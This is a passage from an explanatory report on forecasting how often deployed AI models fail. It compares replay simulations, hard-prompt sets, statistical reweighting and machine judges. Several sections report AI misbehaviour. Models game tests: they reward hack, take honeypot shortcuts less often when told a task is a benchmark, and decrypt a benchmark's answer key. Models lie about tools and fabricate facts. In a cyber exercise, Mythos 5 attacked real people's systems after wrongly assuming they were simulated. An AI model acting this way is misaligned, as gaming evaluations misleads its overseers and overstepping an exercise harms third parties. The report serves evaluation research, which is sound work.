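Across all 27 changes, replay predicted the direction correctly 20 times and hard prompts 16 times. Without extremism, the totals are 17 and 16 out of 24. Many of the smaller changes may be noise that no method could predict, so the larger ones are a fairer test. Even there, the evidence that replay predicts direction better comes from few cases. When Williams and colleagues included the categories that have no hard-prompt scores, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

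A model's hard-prompt scores can also change between publications. Williams and colleagues took most of their scores from the GPT-5.4 system card of March 2026, in which GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%. Those scores correctly predicted a rise in the failure rate in production. In the GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later in April, OpenAI reported 7.3% for GPT-5.2 and the same 5.7% for GPT-5.4, which predicts a fall. The predicted change for sexual content involving minors reversed in the same way. Using the April scores where available would reduce the number of correct predictions from seven to five out of 13.

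OpenAI says the scores for older models come from their latest versions, and results vary somewhat between runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. Regression to the mean may also affect comparisons between models, since OpenAI built the set around earlier failures.

### How close the forecast rates came

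The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 turns. The last column gives the forecast based on no change from GPT-5.2.

| Category | Measured rate | Replay forecast | Hard-prompt estimate | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
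| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

Replay's forecast was closer than the hard-prompt estimate in six of the nine categories that had both. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later counted. On that measure, replay was better on average, with a *p*-value of 0.047. Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism accounted for about 97% of the advantage. GPT-5.4 had a perfect hard-prompt score in the last two, and the formula turned those scores into estimates that were far too low.

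That *p*-value doesn't count as a confirmed prediction, although it is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and these gave a *p*-value of 0.13. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and the *p*-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in their hard-prompt estimates. Fixing it improved those estimates but raised the *p*-value to 0.047. They acknowledge that the final analysis was no longer blind.

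Replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an advantage (*p* = 0.66). This result was largely due to a few common failures. Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, but it badly underestimated how common fabricated facts and calculator hacking would be.

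Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and measured rates, over 60 combinations of category and release. However, some failures are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Both forecasts have a median error of about 1.5×, meaning that the larger of the forecast and measured rates is typically about 1.5 times the smaller.

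In five of the nine categories, the previous model GPT-5.2's production rate was also closer to GPT-5.4's production rate than the hard-prompt estimate was. This suggests that a developer who had production data from the previous model would have gained little by adding the hard-prompt scores.

Replay looks better when only large changes count. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But this split favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in every category of the first group. Developers also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into. Still, they most need to know about large changes, which a forecast of no change can never predict.

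The worst replay forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear after GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× in its summary for a wider audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. It also says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

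These comparisons all use the judge's measured rates, which may differ from the true ones. The same judge counted failures in the simulation and in production, so adding the same rate of false alarms to both would bring their ratio closer to 1. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 15 in production, but the judge adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The measured rates would be 25 and 35, so a threefold forecast error would look like a 1.4-fold error.

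### Why the forecasts missed

A replay forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The old model's users may have sent different requests from the new model's, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions in which the new model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. This gave them three rates for each category:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations
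- the rate from GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- the rate in GPT-5.4's actual replies.

The first two rates come from the same model in the same simulated conditions, so any difference beyond chance comes from the conversations. The last two come from the same model and the same traffic, so their difference comes from the simulation.

If the three rates are 10, 20 and 30 per 100,000, the change in conversations makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2 and the simulation by a further factor of 1.5, for a total factor of 3. If the first rate were 40 instead of 10, the two errors would be as large as before but would partly cancel, and the forecast would be only a third too high.

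For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. On calculator hacking, where the error was 21-fold, the conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5, and the simulation for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software than production uses, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools such as web search are also hard to reproduce.

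Hard prompts differ so much from ordinary requests that their failure rates are often hundreds of times too high. When the researchers used a random sample of real requests instead, the remaining difference in case mix between one model's users and the next's was a smaller problem than the test conditions. But these models were released within months of each other in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution that a major new feature, a world event or a change in who allows their data to be used could shift the mix much further.

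The mix also changes while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to OpenAI's instructions to its models rather than from users. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

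OpenAI's later results suggest that the simulation has improved. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and getting rates with a median error of 1.2× relative to production. Most of the errors were small enough to be chance. Because the requests were the same on both sides, this tests only the simulated conditions and doesn't show how well the method would forecast a new model's rates.

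OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. When it ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the newer simulation, it found no significant change in harassment, although its published forecasts were about 56 violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The only significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't adjust for the number of categories, so one of those changes could easily be chance.

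### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can replay conversations from WildChat in place of ChatGPT's traffic, which they can't sample. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates differed from the measured production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production conversations. For most categories, the average difference was within a factor of three.

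WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and its users were unusual, so an error of 2.44× is surprisingly small. By comparison, GPT-5.1's failure rates on hard prompts were more than a hundred times its production rates in every category except extremism. Neither collection has the same mix of requests as production, but only the hard prompts were chosen because a model had failed on them. A random sample from a somewhat different population seems to predict production rates much better than a set of failures selected from the right population.

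WildChat is less useful for comparing similar models. When two GPT-5 models were compared, the replayed conversations correctly predicted which would have the lower production rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two researchers who also worked on the main study, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In that study, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, so an individual estimate can be much worse than the average. Replay did reproduce calculator hacking, a failure that came from GPT-5.1 itself, at a rate similar to the one in production. Ordinary requests were enough to trigger it, even though they were written at least a year before that model existed.

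The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks. These categories include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and calculator hacking. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

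Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That number can't be on the same scale as the average errors they give elsewhere, because the six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6×. Sheahan and Carroll also found a significant difference with a measure that allows for chance in rare events. This is better evidence that WildChat is a poor guide to agentic failures, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

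External evaluators are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses to look for misaligned behaviour. Without that reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

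### A synthetic audit with almost the same ranking

One result from the same work suggests that artificial tests can sometimes rank models well. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, generates long, artificial conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. These conversations differ greatly from a random sample of real use.

Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked those 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973, and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

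Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The same general tendency may govern a model's behaviour both in ordinary conversations and when the stakes are high. In that case, either test could replace the other for ranking models. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, and less on the rare and serious failures it is meant to find. The two methods would then agree because they measure the same everyday weaknesses, and both rankings would reveal little about serious misbehaviour.

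Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and two tests will rank models similarly if newer models tend to do better on both. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, which could have made the rankings look more alike than they are.

The Petri result doesn't contradict the weak performance of Challenging Prompts. The 11 models came from several companies and probably differed more than successive versions of GPT-5 do, which would make them easier to rank. An overall score also hides opposite changes, such as a model improving on violence while getting worse on sexual content. And an accurate ranking doesn't provide a failure rate, because two tests can rank models identically even if failures occur in half of the conversations in one test and one per thousand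 in the other.

The judge was also an OpenAI model, ranking OpenAI's models against competitors. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework", since OpenAI's models share similar policies. The order hardly changed when they repeated the ranking with o3, but o3 is an OpenAI model too and could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri, a competitor's tool, is more reassuring, because a judge that strongly favoured OpenAI's models should have produced a different ranking, unless Petri's scores favoured them as well.

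## Differences between test and deployment other than the mix of requests

A test with the right mix of requests can still give the wrong failure rate, because a model may answer the same request differently in a test than in deployment. The worst replay forecast, for calculator hacking, was wrong mainly for this reason.

The earlier identities used the same failure rate, *f*ₖ, for a stratum in the curated set and in deployment. Suppose instead that the model fails on a share *t*ₖ of stratum *k* in tests and a share *u*ₖ in use. An evaluator who knows the deployed shares, *p*ₖ, and applies them to the test results will be wrong by

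error = Σ *p*ₖ (*t*ₖ − *u*ₖ)

Reweighting therefore assumes that, within each stratum, the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Errors in different strata might cancel, but an evaluator can't count on that. In the invented example, the deployed rate was 28 failures per 100,000 requests. If the model failed half as often in tests as in use on plain harmful and borderline requests, an evaluator with perfect weights would predict 17.

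### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking whether each came from production or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

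The six groups tested coding, mathematics, question answering, scheming, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). None was a set of harmful requests. Challenging Prompts may be harder to recognise because real users wrote its items, so the 98.9% figure may not apply to it.

The detector was also answering a direct question, which may never come up in a model's reasoning while it does a task. Williams and colleagues therefore searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work.

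| | Production | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labelled the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning contained metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every reward-hacking test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only about one in 80 of them. On all three measures, replayed conversations were much closer to production than the alignment tests were.

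Searching a model's written reasoning will miss any recognition of a test that the model doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in models' internal activity. In every model they studied, a simple classifier using that activity could separate test from non-test contexts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was present even in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

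Newer models seem to consider very often that they might be in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no test awareness to nearly matching their American counterparts within a few months.

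### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could suspect or recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in use, so the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show whether the model behaves differently when tested.

For Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, the card gives little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

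In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared how often Qwen3-32B, an open model, refused harmful prompts when its reasoning mentioned a test and when it didn't. They drew 500 responses to each of 55 prompts that had made the model especially likely to mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when its reasoning stated that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning stated that the user was testing its safety.

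Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If test awareness caused the whole difference in refusal rates and never arose in deployment, the model would comply with about 65% of these requests in deployment, compared with 55% in the test. The true effect could be smaller, because a blatantly dangerous request may cause both test awareness and refusal. Giving each prompt equal weight cuts the refusal gap between safety-test awareness and no awareness from 45 percentage points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks about testing into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect, but they describe its direction inconsistently.

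*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting shortcut to see whether a model will cheat. The only change between conditions was a line added to the prompt telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's dropped only from 57% to 53%.

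Such a difference can distort a comparison between models. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the added line and about 7.6 times as often with it. Most of Fable 5.2's apparent advantage in the second comparison came from its response to the line. The result covers a single honeypot, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The 34% isn't a deployment rate either, because the honeypot was fairly obvious even without the line.

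These experiments suggest that a model looks safer than it is when it recognises that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

OpenAI researchers found the reverse in tests of agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) covers long tasks in which an agent runs into an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations. The gaps were largest in the models whose output most often misidentified the purpose of the test.

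Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Describing the test's objective did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour as well as testing. The two results also came from different models, so they don't necessarily conflict.

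A model that recognises a benchmark can also do things it couldn't do in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted its answer key, which users' questions don't have.

In the studies that report effect sizes, these effects are much smaller than the effect of the mix of requests. The added line changed Fable 5.2's rate by a factor of about five, whereas failure rates on hard prompts are often hundreds of times those in production. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain most of that gap, but its effect could easily be larger than the median 1.5-fold error of a replay forecast.

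### Real people mistaken for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The model had real internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

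*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

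The nine runs in 43 don't give a rate for ordinary use, because few users set such exercises. A better score in a rerun would also be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

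### Filters, system prompts and scaffolds

AISI ran its exercise without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Leaving out a filter raises the measured failure rate more in some strata than in others, because each filter targets particular harms. A filter for weapons requests would do little about harassment. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a missing filter by dividing every stratum's rate by the same number.

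A deployed model also follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. It may run inside a scaffold, a program that breaks up tasks, calls tools or passes work between several copies of a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studies scaffolds and cites earlier work in which system prompts shaped agents' behaviour as much as the underlying model did.

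Gringras compared six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, a second scaffold uses several agents, and map-reduce divides a prompt among "workers" and combines their answers. Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 responses.

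Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered as equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The format of the questions seems to explain much of this result. Many were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided the prompt, so the workers treated these questions as open-ended. In a separate experiment, changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended shifted most scores by about 5 to 20 points, though not always in the same direction. Part of that shift may come from scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. When Gringras used a scaffold that showed every worker the whole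 question, scores barely changed. On open-ended questions, 837 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with this scaffold and 843 without it.

The averages also hid large changes in individual models. Across all models, 33.8% of direct answers on the sycophancy benchmark were free of sycophancy, almost the same as the 34.5% across all four set-ups. But with map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

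The study's results can't be used to correct red-team rates, because its benchmarks don't measure compliance with harmful requests and its scaffolds aren't those of any particular product. The results do support testing each set-up separately. An evaluator could treat the same kind of request in two products as two strata, but the work grows quickly, because ten kinds of request in four set-ups would require estimating 40 failure rates.

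### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to test realistically because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs or contact online services, and each result affects what it does next. Rebuilding those files, programs and services exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

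Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI's employees, all from cases where they had the complete state of the code. When the new model called a tool, the simulator wrote a plausible reply with help from several sources:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
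- a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

The original run also let the simulator reproduce failures such as a service outage. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which every tool worked perfectly could make an agent look safer than it is.

To check the simulation's realism, Williams and colleagues showed a GPT-5.4-based detector two continuations of the same run, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the added sources and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

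That result shows only that this detector couldn't tell the two apart, and a more capable one might. A convincing reply can also be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next. Comparing failure rates is a more relevant check. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex runs, the failure rates were similar to those in real use.

If a new model takes a very different path from the old one, the original run contains fewer calls that the simulator can copy, so the simulator has to invent more of the replies. The simulation is therefore likely to be less reliable the more the new model's behavior differs from its predecessor's.

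## Reweighting a curated set to match deployment

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in use, an evaluator still has to correct for the mix of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) omits this step. Its method draws 9,000 responses to 90 prompts from each model, averages the prompts' failure rates, and multiplies that average by the number of queries the deployed model will receive. For the invented 1,000-prompt set, this calculation would predict 243,200 failures per million requests, when the true number is 280.

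### From curated failures to a deployed rate

Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification, which means giving each group the share it has in the population. For a curated set, this takes four steps:

1. Define strata that apply equally well to curated prompts and logged requests.
2. Label a random sample of logged requests to estimate each stratum's share of traffic.
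3. Calculate the model's failure rate in each stratum of the curated set.
4. Multiply each failure rate by the stratum's share of traffic and add the results.

In the invented example, this recovers the true rate of 28 failures per 100,000 requests.

Weighting individual prompts gives the same answer. A prompt's importance weight, *v*, is the probability of that kind of request in deployment divided by its probability in the test set (*p* ÷ *q*, the inverse of the ratio *w* used earlier). With *n* prompts, and *h*ᵢ equal to 1 if the model fails on prompt *i* and 0 otherwise,

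deployed rate ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) Σ *v*ᵢ *h*ᵢ

| Stratum | Prompts | Importance weight | What one curated failure adds to the estimate, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-wrapped | 800 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |
| Plain harmful | 150 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| Borderline | 50 | 0.6 | 60 |

One failure on a borderline prompt counts as much as 2,400 failures on wrapped ones, so the estimate depends mostly on 50 of the 1,000 prompts. The usual formula for effective sample size under weighting is

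(Σ *v*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *v*ᵢ²

which gives about 68 here. The formula considers only the weights, so it is a rough guide, but the standard error is also poor, at 27 failures per 100,000 for a true rate of 28.

Borderline requests cause 43% of the deployed failures, yet there is an 82% chance that none of the 50 borderline prompts will fail. The estimate averages 16 per 100,000 when none fail and 76 when one does. The method is right on average, but a single run will usually give a figure well below or far above the truth.

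The shares of traffic are much easier to estimate than the failure rates. If a developer labelled 10,000 randomly chosen requests from the logs, the shares would contribute an error of about 4.5 per 100,000, compared with 27 from the curated results. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on testing borderline prompts than on estimating the shares more exactly.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

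Requests differ in topic, wording, language and length, and a table with a row for every combination would have almost no prompts in most rows. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe a method that avoids this problem for clinical prediction models. It assumes that researchers know the outcomes of patients in one population but only the characteristics of patients in another. They train a classifier to tell which population a patient came from, and the weights are proportional to its predicted odds that the patient came from the second.

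For a curated set, the classifier would be trained to distinguish curated prompts from logged requests. Suppose it is trained on the 1,000 curated prompts, 50 of which are borderline, and 100,000 logged requests, about 3,000 of which are borderline. The odds that a borderline request came from the logs are then 3,000 to 50, or 60. The logs contain 100 times as many requests as the curated set, so the evaluator divides by 100 and recovers the weight of 0.6.

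Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which prediction errors were larger for the kinds of patients more common in the new population. For one model, the true average squared error in that population was 45.8. Over 10,000 runs, the unweighted estimate averaged 22.5 and the weighted estimate averaged 45.8. They gave the classifier the correct form and only one characteristic to consider, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

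Reweighting is harder with real prompts because a classifier may separate curated prompts from deployment prompts too well. GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every traditional evaluation transcript, often from its format. If a classifier did the same with curated prompts, most of them would get weights near zero and a few would get very large ones. Some of the cues it used would also be irrelevant. For example, an exam-style layout may reveal where a prompt came from without changing how often the model fails on it.

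The evaluator needs to match only the features that affect failure, which Steingrimsson and colleagues call prediction error modifiers. In Elie and Coste's data on cervical smears, smoking, European origin and education each seemed to affect the smear's accuracy when analysed separately. None of the three had an independent effect in a model that also included age, the type of clinic and a test for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. A similar analysis of red-team results could show that, for example, prompt length doesn't affect failure once the evaluator accounts for the topic and the attack.

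### Modelling the failures as well

The evaluator can also fit an outcome model to the curated results instead of weighting them, use it to estimate the chance of failure on each logged request, and average those estimates. This can make better use of small strata because the model also learns from similar prompts in other strata. But if its predictions are wrong for the requests that make up most of the traffic, the average will be wrong too.

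A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. Let *m* be the outcome model's predicted chance of failure. Then

deployed rate ≈ average of *m* over logged requests + (1 ÷ *n*) Σ *v*ᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

The second term uses the curated results to correct the outcome model's errors. The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the weights are right.

In the invented example, borderline requests add 12 failures per 100,000. If the outcome model predicts a failure rate of 0.3% for them instead of the true 0.4%, it estimates 9 failures. With the correct weight of 0.6, the second term adds the missing 3. With an incorrect weight of 0.3, the second term adds only 1.5, for a total of 10.5. The model's prediction is 25% too low and the weight is 50% too low, but the two errors multiply, so the combined estimate is only 12.5% too low.

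*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) found that this kind of estimator performed better than plain weighting in simulations and on lung cancer screening data. But if none of the 50 borderline prompts fails, the data contain little information for fitting the outcome model or estimating the correction.

### Combining machine and human labels

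Expert verdicts are expensive, so evaluators often have a machine judge's verdict on every reply and a human verdict on only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by taking the judge's failure rate on all the replies and subtracting the judge's average error on a random subset that people have checked.

Suppose a judge flags 33% of 10,000 replies to wrapped prompts. Experts read a random 500 of them and find failures in 29%, while the judge flagged 32% of the same 500. The judge's rate on that sample is three percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 30%. If the judge and the experts disagree on 7% of replies, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for an estimate from the experts' verdicts alone. The experts would have to read nearly 1,400 replies to match that precision without the judge.

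Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, developed a version that estimates a separate rate for each kind of item and can combine several machine signals. Its gain in efficiency is

1 ÷ [1 − (1 − π)*R*²]

where π is the share of items with human labels and *R*² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the machine signals explain. On eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and common sense, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 11 times.

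The gain would be much smaller for rare failures. The hypothetical judge described earlier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies. On the curated set, where 24.3% of replies are failures, its *R*² is about 0.87, and a small set of human labels could be as informative as one up to 7.6 times its size. In deployed traffic, where only 28 replies per 100,000 are failures, most of the judge's flags are false alarms. Its *R*² falls to 0.18, and the maximum gain falls to about 1.2 times. The method should therefore help more on the curated strata than on a random sample of traffic.

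Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of deployment requests, so it corrects the judge's errors but not a mismatch in the mix of requests. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also derived a deployment-weighted score that applies importance weights to the human and machine labels, but they tested only the unweighted version.

The human labels may also go out of date when the model changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a correction fitted to one model can fail on another even with the same prompts, because the new model may write in a style that the judge scores too high or too low. It recommends checking whether the corrected judge's average error is zero for each new model. If it isn't, evaluators should recalibrate the judge or not quote an absolute rate.

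### Missing requests, broad strata and old traffic

Reweighting requires every kind of deployed request to appear in the test set, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. The invented set fails this condition because it contains no ordinary requests, which make up 96.48% of traffic. Reweighting can't correct for their absence because their weight would be 96.48% divided by zero, which is undefined. The estimate of 28 per 100,000 is right only because the example assumes the model never fails on ordinary requests.

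The problem shows up in the weights, which should average 1 across the set but average 0.035 here because the tested strata make up only 3.5% of traffic. Some estimators, including the deployment-weighted score of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, divide by the sum of the weights. In this example, that would give 795 failures per 100,000, which is the rate for the tested kinds of request only.

Adding ordinary requests to the set restores overlap, but the evaluator would need about 29,000 of them, with no failures, to establish with 95% confidence that ordinary requests add no more than 10 failures per 100,000. At that size, the evaluator would mostly be sampling deployment directly, with the curated prompts as a supplement.

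Strata must also be narrow enough that curated and deployed requests within each one are about equally hard. Suppose 45 of the 50 borderline prompts are medical questions on which the model never fails, and five are requests for fiction on which it fails 4% of the time. The average is 0.4%, as before. If half of the borderline requests in deployment are for fiction, the true failure rate for borderline requests is 2%, and the total is 76 failures per 100,000 instead of 28. Splitting the stratum would correct this, but the estimate for half of all borderline requests would then come from only five prompts.

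A doctor who adjusts a published result for disease prevalence uses two strata, sick and healthy, that are too broad. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn that this adjustment corrects only part of the difference between populations. In Elie and Coste's study, for example, a single specificity figure for all healthy women would hide the large gap between the two clinics.

Finally, the shares have to be current. An estimate based on last month's logs would miss the tenfold rise in wrapped requests considered earlier. The evaluator can easily correct the estimate with new logs, because the failure rates still hold. Each increase of 0.01 percentage points in the share of wrapped requests adds three failures per 100,000 requests.

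Attackers can also switch to a more effective attack without sending more requests. If the new attack worked 90% of the time instead of 30%, wrapped requests would be just as common but would cause 18 failures per 100,000 instead of 6. The developer couldn't detect this by measuring the shares again and would have to test the new attack.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the same contrast in experiments with systems that answer a query only when they are confident. When queries outside a system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. When the inputs stayed the same but the outcomes changed, the weights contained no information about the change, and only new labels helped. Monitoring was also slow and caught a 2.5% change in outcomes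 within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Tests against a known answer

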